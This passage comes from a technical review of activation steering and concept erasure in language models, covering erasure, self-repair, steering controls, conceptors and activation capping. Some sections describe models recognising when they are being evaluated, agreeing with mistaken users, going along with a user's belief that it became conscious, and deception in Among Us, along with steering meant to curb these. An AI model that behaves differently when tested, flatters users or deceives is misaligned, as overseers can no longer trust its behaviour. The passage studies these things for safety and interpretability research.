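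One could also try to erase the concept from such products. A kernel is a similarity function that lets a linear method work as if the data included many nonlinear combinations of the coordinates. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to erase gender from GloVe, a set of word vectors in which each word has one fixed vector. They alternated between training a classifier to predict gender from the expanded features and training a projection to prevent that prediction. They then trained a small network to make the equivalent change to the original vectors.

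Before the edit, classifiers with any of the kernels were more than 99 per cent accurate. Afterwards, classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser averaged between 49 and 75 per cent, depending on the kernel. Guessing gives about 50 per cent. Other classifiers could still recover the information. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with a differently tuned polynomial kernel was still 98 per cent accurate. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel the eraser had used.

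Measuring only stereotyped associations would have made the removal look more successful. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested how strongly male and female names were associated with scientific and artistic fields. This score fell from 1.56 to about 0.7 with every kernel, including the linear one, even though a small network could still predict gender from the same vectors almost perfectly.

Density matching aims to make the groups' whole distributions the same, so that no classifier has anything to go on. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. For gender, it minimises

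MMD² = (average similarity of two men) + (average similarity of two women) − 2 × (average similarity of a man and a woman)

where the similarity of x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). With this choice, the quantity (the squared maximum mean discrepancy) is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the four-point example, keeping only the first coordinate achieves this, because men and women then both have the values 1 and −1. It costs one of the two dimensions, along with anything else that dimension encoded.

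The cost is also high in practice. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied LEACE and then LEOPARD to BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for the biographies, and trained new neural networks to predict gender and profession:

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| None (guessing) | 53.5% | 33.5% |

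Two earlier nonlinear methods left gender accuracy at 56 to 59 per cent and profession accuracy at 51 to 56 per cent, so LEOPARD is a clear improvement when it keeps 150 dimensions. But it then deletes 618 dimensions, while LEACE deletes one. The classifiers were trained on the edited vectors, and a language model's later layers, which are not, would probably perform much worse.

Even 54 per cent is not proof that the information is gone, because a larger network, or one trained on more data, might still find it.

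### What refitting brings back

The measured effect also depends on whether the classifier is refitted after the edit. In Belrose and colleagues' biography experiment, LEACE cut the gap between the profession classifier's hit rates for men and women from 0.198 to 0.084 with the classifier's weights unchanged. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

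This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers the prediction of gender across the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. In the earlier example where profession and gender match in 90 per cent of cases, LEACE moved people in profession 1 to 0.2 if they had the usual gender and to 1.8 if they did not. The averages for men and women are then equal overall, but within the profession the two groups are far apart, so a new classifier can treat them differently. LEOPARD has the same limitation. With 50 dimensions left, new classifiers could barely detect gender, yet the gap for a newly trained profession classifier fell only from 0.156 to 0.082.

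Steering leaves the weights of later layers fixed, so the lower figure, 0.084, is the better guide to how an edit affects the system it was applied to. The higher figure indicates what could happen if someone fine-tuned the model with the edit in place or trained a new classifier on the edited activations.

### Later layers can compensate

Even with fixed weights, the layers after an edit can compute something different because their input has changed, and this sometimes makes up for what the edit removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output for other prompts, recorded how far the score of the model's top answer fell, and compared that drop with the amount the layer had directly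 added to the score.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the leading answer's score. Removing a layer's contribution of 10 points would therefore lower the score by only about 3, instead of the 10 expected if nothing else changed. Part of the compensation came from other attention layers. For example, when they replaced the output of layer 18, layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score and now lowered it less.

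Dropout cannot be the cause, because this model was trained without it. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network learns to manage without them.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of self-repair, in which a model compensates for a removed component, to the final normalisation. Suppose a token's score is 8 before normalisation, with 2 of those points coming from one attention head, and normalisation divides by 4. The score is then 2, and without the head it would be 6/4 = 1.5 if the divisor stayed the same. But removing the head's output usually shortens the vector being normalised, which lowers the divisor. If the divisor falls to 3.5, the score is 1.71, and normalisation alone has restored about two-fifths of the loss. In the study, the divisor fell for 91 per cent of the tokens examined when a head's output was swapped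 for its output on another text, and for all of them when it was set to zero.

A weak effect is therefore poor evidence that the deleted component was unimportant. McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers, so it is unknown whether models compensate as much for a single deleted direction. After erasing a concept at one layer, a researcher can check whether it is still absent from later layers by training new classifiers on them with the edit active. If the classifiers can detect the concept again, the later layers have rebuilt it, perhaps from other tokens.

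### Recovery in the middle of an answer

A model can also compensate for steering partway through a text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical topics while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every generated token. In one case, they amplified a feature for body positions while asking Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering was still on.

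Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses and produced a better answer than its first attempt in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models improved on their first attempt in fewer than 1 per cent. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they miss any answer that returned to the topic without comment. Recovery was most common within a narrow range of steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetition.

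Off-topic text was enough to trigger restarts without steering, so the restarts do not show that the model detects tampering with its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the same model the off-topic openings without steering, it restarted 7 to 13.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 per cent under steering. Its corrections also succeeded about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about half under steering.

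On-topic context accounts for about half of the recovery in relevance after the restart. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic opening, 30.4 when it continued an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. The model's correction may be a more effective kind of context, or some internal mechanism may contribute.

An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of restarted answers from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent, so a prompt's wording can change how well steering appears to work. These experiments used only added vectors and did not test whether models recover in the same way from suppression or projection.

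### An effect through an unused pathway

An edit may change the output as intended, but by a route that the unedited model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for interchange interventions that copy only the part of an activation lying in a chosen subspace.

Their argument works in a network with three hidden values. Given a number x, it computes the activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first coordinate tracks the input, but the output ignores it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now run the network on 1 and copy parts of the activation for 5 into it:

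| Part copied | Edited activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row has no component along the third coordinate, where the network's real computation takes place. It still appears to carry the input, because copying it gives exactly the output for 5. Copying it takes the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second, and the output weights then double that half. No input could produce (3, 2, 1), because the second coordinate is always zero in the unedited network.

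Projection can mislead in the same way. Projecting this direction out turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is zero for every x. The third coordinate still contains the input in full, but the second cancels its contribution to the output, so the edit seems to have removed the input.

Makelov and colleagues test for this by splitting a direction into a part that the later weights ignore and a part that they use, then intervening only on the part they use. In the example, that part is the second coordinate, and copying it has no effect. In GPT-2, they found a direction inside a feed-forward block that changed which of two names the model predicted, but most of its effect disappeared in this test.

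Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in a published reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad. It also covers explanations that most people would accept, so the test can reject good explanations. They attribute the illusions found in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their reply makes it hard to treat a failed test as a refutation, but what happens in the toy example remains possible. The route that produced an output matters for claims about what the model normally uses and for predictions about new inputs, though it may not matter to someone who only wants that output.

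### Comparison with random directions

A steering vector's effect may come partly from the size of the disturbance rather than its direction. The standard control is to add random vectors of equal length and measure their effect. But vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead scaled every vector until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.1.

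They tested a difference-in-means vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. On 128 questions, it raised the score of the wanted answer relative to the unwanted one by an average of 4.23. They compared it with three sets of 320 control vectors:

| Control vectors | Spread of cosines with the learned vector (standard deviation) | 95th percentile of effects | Number above 4.23 |
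|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random directions within the top eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| The learned vector's own data, with random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

The random directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5 per cent of the learned vector's 4.23. Opposite directions were equally likely to be sampled, so their effects would cancel out on average if the score responded in proportion to the vector. The positive average suggests that a disturbance of this size tends to push the score in the wanted direction whatever it represents, and that attributing the full 4.23 to the concept would be a mistake.

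Random directions are also a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the learned vector. The control in the last row is a harder test. It takes the difference within each pair of examples, flips its sign at random and then averages, which is meant to break the link with the behaviour while keeping everything else. With two pairs whose differences are (4, 1) and (4, −1), the learned vector is (4, 0). The four possible sign patterns give (4, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−4, 0), so half of the controls are the learned vector or its exact opposite. Adding more pairs does not fix this, because the overlap depends on how closely the individual differences point the same way. The learned vector's average effect exceeded the first two sets of controls, but not the third, under a threshold fixed in advance.

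The effect of the 960 control vectors also grew with their alignment to the learned vector. Those with a cosine of about 0.3 to it had 73 per cent of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85 per cent. So the learned direction works better than a random one, but many directions only partly aligned with it work nearly as well. These results cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues did the alignment analysis after the fact.

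For a projection, the matching control is to erase a random subspace of the same rank and, ideally, the same variance. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar control for suppression. Clamping 26 features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. When they instead clamped other features that were active as often and as strongly, the rate was 4.2 per cent, a change within the margin of error. It is therefore hard to attribute the drop simply to the loss of 26 active features.

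### Reversing the sign

If a direction controls a behaviour, subtracting it should do the opposite of adding it. Luo and colleagues' vector passed this test, with an effect of −3.90 when reversed. This rules out mere disruption of the model, because the effect of disruption should not change sign.

Knowing that a direction detects a concept is not enough to tell whether adding or subtracting it will suppress the concept. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that align with examples of a concept, yet suppress the concept when added and promote it when subtracted.

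A vector can also change answers in the intended direction without representing the intended concept. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user asserted something false and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two ways of scoring the answers. When the user was wrong, steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered that score in three of the four, as one would expect from a vector for contradicting people. Testing only with mistaken users can't distinguish such a vector from a vector for truth.

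The conclusion changed again when people read the models' free-form answers. With steering, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, and slightly more often when the user was right. Steering hardly changed how often Qwen did so in either case.

### Directions for evaluation awareness

Conclusions about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can depend heavily on these controls. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was dealing with a real user or an evaluator.

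The direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. At the best layer of each model, it ranked a random pair of prompts correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, while random directions stayed near 50. It was much worse at predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention being tested. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models the best random direction did better. Without the random directions for comparison, a correlation of 0.15 might have looked like a weak but real link. But at least 94 per cent of the responses showed no sign of awareness, so any direction had little variation to predict.

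Adding the direction still made models talk about being tested. In the three models with clear results, the average rating for such talk rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. But Heidari and colleagues used random directions as a control only for classification and prediction. Their steering vectors were up to about as long as the average activation, and it is unclear what a random vector of that length would do.

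In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did run that control, on Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along a similar direction changed the results on three tasks, and matched random vectors reproduced none of the changes. But when the model had to judge whether a conversation was a test, steering one way made it answer yes to almost everything, and steering the other way made it answer no. Both made it worse at telling tests from real use. A direction can therefore pass the random-vector control and still affect the model's tendency to give a particular answer rather than its ability to recognise tests.

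Such a direction may also reflect vocabulary. *PRISM* (2026) re-examined a published classifier that detected test awareness in Qwen3-32B's activations with 95.1 per cent accuracy. A classifier that only counted words in the same sentences reached 96.5 per cent, relying most on "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". These accuracies don't show whether steering along the first classifier's direction works, which needs a separate control.

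The direction depends on how the researcher words the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and kept the task text identical. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. With different wordings, it fell to 0.37. If Luo and colleagues' results carry over, two directions that far apart could both steer the model well, so steering successfully with one would not show that the model uses that direction for the concept.

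## Do soft projections and limits do less damage than full removal?

One gentler alternative to projecting out a whole direction is to shrink directions by different factors without deleting any. Another is to change a component only when it exceeds a threshold.

### A projection with adjustable factors

Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced the best-known soft projection, the conceptor, to make one network replay any of several stored patterns. A conceptor is a matrix C fitted to a set of activations x. It should reproduce those activations while keeping its own entries small, so it minimises

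E‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖²

Here E is the average over the activations, ‖C‖² is the sum of the squared entries of C, and α is a positive number called the aperture. The first term is smallest when C is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and the second is smallest when C is a matrix of zeros.

Let R be the average of xxᵀ, the matrix of average products between pairs of coordinates. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to C is zero, which gives

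(I − C)R = α⁻²C

Collecting the terms with C gives R = C(R + α⁻²I), and therefore

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

C multiplies an activation's component along each principal direction of R by s/(s + α⁻²), where s is the mean squared component of the training activations along that direction. The factor is one half when s equals α⁻².

| Mean squared component s | Factor at α = 1/3 | Factor at α = 1 | Factor at α = 3 |
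|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wide aperture keeps nearly everything the training activations contain, and a narrow one keeps only their strongest directions. The last row is an exception to this softness, because C completely deletes any direction along which the training activations have no component, whatever the aperture.

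### NOT and AND

Conceptors can be combined by rules that resemble logic. NOT C is I − C, which turns a factor of 0.9 into 0.1 and so suppresses the directions that C keeps. AND combines two conceptors A and B by

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

This reduces to ab/(a + b − ab) along a principal direction that A and B share, where a and b are their respective factors, so the result is large only if both a and b are large.

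| Factor in A | Factor in B | A AND B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The rules need only the two matrices, so one can combine conceptors without going back to the examples behind them.

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) brought the method to language models. It replaced the activation h with βCh, where C is the conceptor matrix and β is the steering strength, and compared this with adding the mean activation for a task. When GPT-J had to produce antonyms, addition reached 21 per cent accuracy, or 31 per cent with a general average subtracted from the vector, while the conceptor reached 52 per cent. Postmus and Abreu left the effect on the model's other abilities to later work.

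*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) steered robot controllers with "success AND NOT failure", combining a conceptor fitted to activations from successful attempts at a task with one fitted to activations from failures. With 15 training attempts per task, average success rose by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots. Two of the three simulated benchmarks used partly trained controllers, because fully trained ones rarely failed.

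They warn that the full operator can be too aggressive, and the first row of the table suggests why. A direction that is strong in both successes and failures gets a factor of 0.10, although it may carry much of what the robot needs in order to move at all. Miao and colleagues therefore blend the result with the original activation:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

At β = 0.3, a factor of 0.10 becomes 0.73.

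### Fewer runaway answers

The most detailed test on language models comes from Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*. They steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on sentiment, political leaning and depression. They computed each conceptor from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences and applied it either by replacement (h′ = βCh) or by interpolation, the blend that Miao and colleagues use.

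They tried many settings of each method and called a setting degenerate if its answers averaged more than twice the length of the unsteered model's, because repetitive text tends to continue to the length limit.

| Method | Degenerate settings |
|---|---|
| Adding the mean activation | 58% |
| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
| Adding a difference in means | 30% |
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |

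Interpolation accounts for the low failure rate, since replacement with the same kind of matrix failed more often than adding a difference in means. The percentages also depend on which strengths the researchers tried. Interpolation with a small β barely changes the activation, so it is unlikely to fail. A fairer comparison would measure the damage each method does when all of them change the concept by the same amount.

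Interpolation was also less effective than replacement. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured the share of prompts on which a classifier rated the steered answer higher for the concept than the unsteered one. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, excluding the most extreme strengths, the median setting scored 40 per cent with interpolation and 52 per cent with replacement.

The best settings did much better, with 82 per cent for sentiment and 74 per cent for political leaning on a test set of 50 prompts. But picking the best of many settings on so few prompts rewards lucky ones. On 500 new prompts, the gains were smaller:

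| Model and method | Sentiment | Political leaning | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, conceptor | 68% | 53% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, better of the two additive methods | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B, conceptor | 72% | 60% | 57% |
| Gemma-2-9B, better of the two additive methods | 61% | 51% | 55% |

A share measured on 500 prompts can easily be off by 4 percentage points, so the advantage is clear for sentiment in both models and for political leaning in the larger one, but doubtful elsewhere.

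### What the conceptor keeps

The sum of a conceptor's factors gives the effective number of directions it keeps. With 200 training sentences, at most 200 factors can be above zero. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, at an aperture of 10, the sum averaged 196.4 across layers. The average factor within the span of the training sentences was therefore about 0.98, which means the conceptors filtered out very little within that span.

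Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the 200 sentences span at most 200 of them, so at least 2,104 directions get a factor of zero. At this aperture, replacement is close to a hard projection that keeps the directions the sentences span and deletes the other 91 per cent of the space. That would explain why replacement so often produces degenerate text.

Interpolation with β = 0.3 keeps about 99 per cent of each component inside the span and shrinks everything outside it to 70 per cent. Because the next block normalises its input, the effect on that block is much the same as leaving the outside components unchanged and making the inside ones about 1.4 times larger. The softness comes mostly from β rather than the conceptor's graded factors. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did, however, tune the aperture when steering, and a narrower aperture would have been more selective.

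The space spanned by 200 sentences about sentiment also reflects their topics, grammar and length. A control conceptor fitted to 200 unrelated sentences would show how much of the effect depends on the concept. The sums cannot exceed 200, so they mostly reflect the number of sentences, although Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues interpret the slightly higher sums for political leaning (197.3) and depression (197.8) as a sign that these concepts are more complex.

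A second limitation comes from pooling the two poles of each concept. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on every training sentence would leave both R and C unchanged. The conceptor therefore doesn't specify which pole to favour. In a multiple-choice test on political questions, it raised the probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to left-leaning answers from 0.64 to 0.80, strengthening the side the model already favoured. Separate conceptors for the two poles, like those of Miao and colleagues, avoid this problem.

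Pooling the two poles also affects the comparison with other methods. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues changed the difference-in-means baseline to treat both poles alike, subtracting the mean activation for random sentences from the mean for both poles combined. The usual vector, the positive mean minus the negative mean, distinguishes between the poles, and the experiment doesn't show that conceptors outperform it.

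One argument is that a conceptor can achieve anything addition can, because the ten strongest directions in the pooled sentiment data capture at least 95 per cent of the usual difference-in-means vector in the Gemma models. But a conceptor, like any scaling, can't introduce a component that is absent, so it can't move a neutral activation towards positive or negative sentiment as addition can.

AND NOT gave more selective results on two overlapping topics, abortion and LGBTQ rights. Each question offered one answer related to both topics, one related only to abortion, one related only to LGBTQ rights and one neutral answer. At the best setting, steering with "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" raised the probability of the abortion-only answer from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered that of the LGBTQ-only answer from 0.31 to 0.22.

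### When a suppressing filter enlarges

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, examined NOT by itself. Their edit was

h′ = m + β(I − C)(h − m)

where m is the mean activation on examples of a trait such as sycophancy. Here C is fitted to deviations from that mean, so s is the variance along a direction. The edit multiplies a deviation from m by β/(1 + α²s).

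The experiments used an aperture of 0.05 and a strength of 2, both carried over from the earlier work on GPT-J. At these settings, a direction shrinks only if its variance exceeds 400. No direction's variance did, in any of the three models or for any of the seven traits. The NOT operation, which should have suppressed each trait's main directions, therefore enlarged all of them, by a factor of at least 1.66.

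Razdan and Balamurugan then removed C from the formula, keeping m and β, and compared 480 pairs of answers for four of the traits. The average difference in trait strength ranged from −4.75 to 5.25 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and trait. All twelve confidence intervals included zero, though some were wide enough to allow a real effect. The fitted matrix still changed the wording of 285 answers. Without this control, one might have attributed the effects of the centre and the doubling to the conceptor.

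Wider apertures give C more influence. At an aperture of 2, all 21 combinations of model and trait had at least one direction that shrank. The behavioural comparison covered only the original setting, so it doesn't rule out useful suppression at wider apertures.

Even when NOT shrinks a direction, it never deletes it, because 1/(1 + α²s) is always above zero. Like other partial suppression, the edit is therefore reversible and can't hide a concept from a classifier trained afterwards. New classifiers detected the traits with 89 per cent accuracy both before and after the edit, where guessing would give 50 per cent. LEACE reduced this to 66 per cent by deleting one dimension.

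### A floor on the Assistant Axis

The best-studied limit is the floor that Lu and colleagues used to keep models in their assistant persona. They call it activation capping:

h′ = h − v min(v·h − t, 0)

The edit raises the component v·h to the threshold t if it is lower, and otherwise changes nothing.

To find v, Lu and colleagues had each model play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost. They recorded 1,200 responses per character to a shared list of 240 questions, kept those in which the model fully took on the role, and averaged their activations into one vector per character. They also recorded the model answering as its usual Assistant self. The Assistant Axis at each layer is the mean activation from those answers minus the mean of the character vectors.

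They tried setting t to the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the components in their recorded responses. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between preventing harmful answers and preserving ability. Capping had to cover several layers at once to have a useful effect. The best ranges were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts meant to draw them out. Anthropic, which supported the research, reports a drop of roughly 50 per cent in its summary. Capping did not lower scores on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so results on new prompts could be somewhat worse.

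They also replayed individual long conversations with and without the floor. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had awakened the model's consciousness, and Qwen went along with it when the floor was absent. With the floor, Qwen responded to the same messages with appropriate caution.

Lu and colleagues note that the floor they set for capping is close to the average for ordinary Assistant responses. If so, many ordinary responses must fall below it, and the edit changes them too, although Anthropic describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behaviour alone. Responses just below the floor move only slightly, which may be why the benchmark scores held up. Meek and colleagues, who put a ceiling on their cheating direction, say that a threshold with a stronger effect also has a larger footprint.

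A floor does lose some information because it raises every component below t to t. At that layer, slight and extreme departures from the Assistant persona then look the same along this direction. The ability most likely to suffer is playing a character when a user wants one, which none of the four benchmarks tests.

The floor can also fail to change behaviour that doesn't depend on the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) studied models whose fine-tuning had changed their trust and cooperation and also moved them away from the Assistant end of the axis. Applying the published floor for Qwen3-32B did not change the attitudes the models had learned.

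### English thresholds in other languages

Lu and colleagues calibrated their floor on English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 characters and 50 questions. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate runs in English gave 0.969, so random variation in the method can't explain most of the difference.

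Yoo and colleagues then compared the English floor with the model's average activation in each language when it answered as itself. The English average was above the floor, and the averages for all 30 other languages were below it. Capping activations at the English floor would therefore alter ordinary answers in all 30. The changes would generally be largest in languages with little text on the web, whose averages tended to be furthest below the floor.

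Using the English direction for Swahili is also a problem, because the cosine between the two axes is only 0.378. Moving one unit along the English axis therefore moves the activation 0.378 units along the Swahili axis and 0.93 units at right angles to it. This mismatch may matter less in practice than the threshold. When Yoo and colleagues added vectors in nine languages, using a language's own axis instead of the English one changed the rate of harmful answers by only about 2 percentage points.

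They measured where the activations lie in the other languages but did not apply capping there, so its effect on answers is unknown. They also relied on machine translations that no native speakers had checked. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a floor calibrated on English stays inactive during ordinary use in other languages. Separate thresholds for each language would be a simple first remedy.

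### Moving past the threshold

Some methods use a threshold to decide whether to act, then move the activation well beyond it. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared two of these with adding a fixed vector. They trained a linear classifier to separate responses with a wanted trait from responses without it. Its weights give the direction v, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m. Both selective methods leave an activation alone if its component p = v·h is at least m. Below m, they differ:

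- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sets the component to μ + ασ, where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in responses with the trait
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − p), which at α = 1 reflects the component across the threshold

Suppose m is 2, the StTP target is 5 and StMP uses α = 1:

| Component before | Add 3 | Floor at 2 | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
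| 1.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

StTP jumps at the threshold, moving a component of 1.9 to 5 but leaving one of 2 unchanged. StMP barely moves activations just below the threshold but moves distant ones further than a floor would. In the experiments, both worked best at high strengths. For honesty, the best α for StTP was 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the average honest response.

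Herbster and colleagues tested honesty and compassion under system prompts that told the model to show the opposite. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| StTP | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| StMP | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

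On single answers, the selective methods had no clear advantage. For compassion, the methods that produced more coherent answers were also less effective. For honesty, StMP's answers were no more coherent than the fixed vector's, and it restored less of the trait.

The methods did different amounts of damage in longer conversations, which ran for five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. Adding a fixed vector caused the most repetition of whole sentences and four-word sequences from earlier turns. StMP caused the least, and in the honesty conversations the model steered with it repeated itself about as much as an unsteered model with an honest prompt. StTP fell in between. In the compassion conversations, coherence declined with the fixed vector but held steady with StMP and StTP.

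The fixed vector also lowered scores on three tests of general ability, and StMP preserved them best. StTP preserved them too, except when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, activations on ordinary prompts fell below the threshold or close to it, so StTP treated neutral text as dishonest and moved its activations all the way to the target. The English floor on the Assistant Axis has the same weakness in other languages, where ordinary text can also fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

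Herbster and colleagues also ran StTP and StMP on honesty tests unlike their training data. On MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, StTP raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6 to 81.2 per cent and StMP raised it to 75.5. Fine-tuning on risky financial data had lowered another copy of Llama to 46.2 per cent. The direction from the original model still raised this copy's score to 79.4 per cent with StTP and 74.6 with StMP.

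In the game Among Us, impostors have to deceive their crewmates. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's share of wins from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with StTP and 80 per cent with StMP. This could mean the impostors became more honest, but they would also lose more often if steering made them play worse.

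## Can an intervention be confined to the contexts and dimensions that need it?

Activation capping checks an activation's component along one direction and moves the activation along that same direction. Other methods separate the two jobs, so that one part of the edit decides when to act and another decides what to change. Most of them fit the formula

h′ = h + α g(h) (m ⊙ v)

The vector v sets the direction of the change, and the strength α sets its size. The gate g(h) scales the whole change by a number, usually between 0 and 1, computed from the current activation. The mask m has one number per dimension, usually 0 or 1, and switches individual dimensions of v on or off. Steering with a fixed vector is the case where the gate and every entry of the mask equal 1.

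With v = (−4, −3) and α = 0.5, the activation (3, 4) changes as follows:

| Gate | Mask | Added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−2, −1.5) | (1, 2.5) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | (1, 4) |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0) | (2.5, 4) |
| 0 | any | (0, 0) | (3, 4) |

### A yes-or-no gate

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate that is either open or shut. Their method, CAST, uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v makes the model refuse a request. The condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, such as harmful ones, and the gate compares the activation with its projection onto c:

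g(h) = 1 if cos(h, projection of h onto c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

With c = (0.8, 0.6), the activation (3, 4) scores 4.8/5 = 0.96. Its opposite, (−3, −4), also scores 0.96, because the projection changes sign along with the activation. The gate therefore measures how close an activation lies to the line through c, but not its direction along that line.

Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, paired each with an ordinary instruction, and took the first principal component of the activations as c. They then used a grid search to choose the threshold θ, the layer and the direction of the comparison that maximised the F1 score, which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. Neither step uses gradient descent. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected a rule that steers whenever the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

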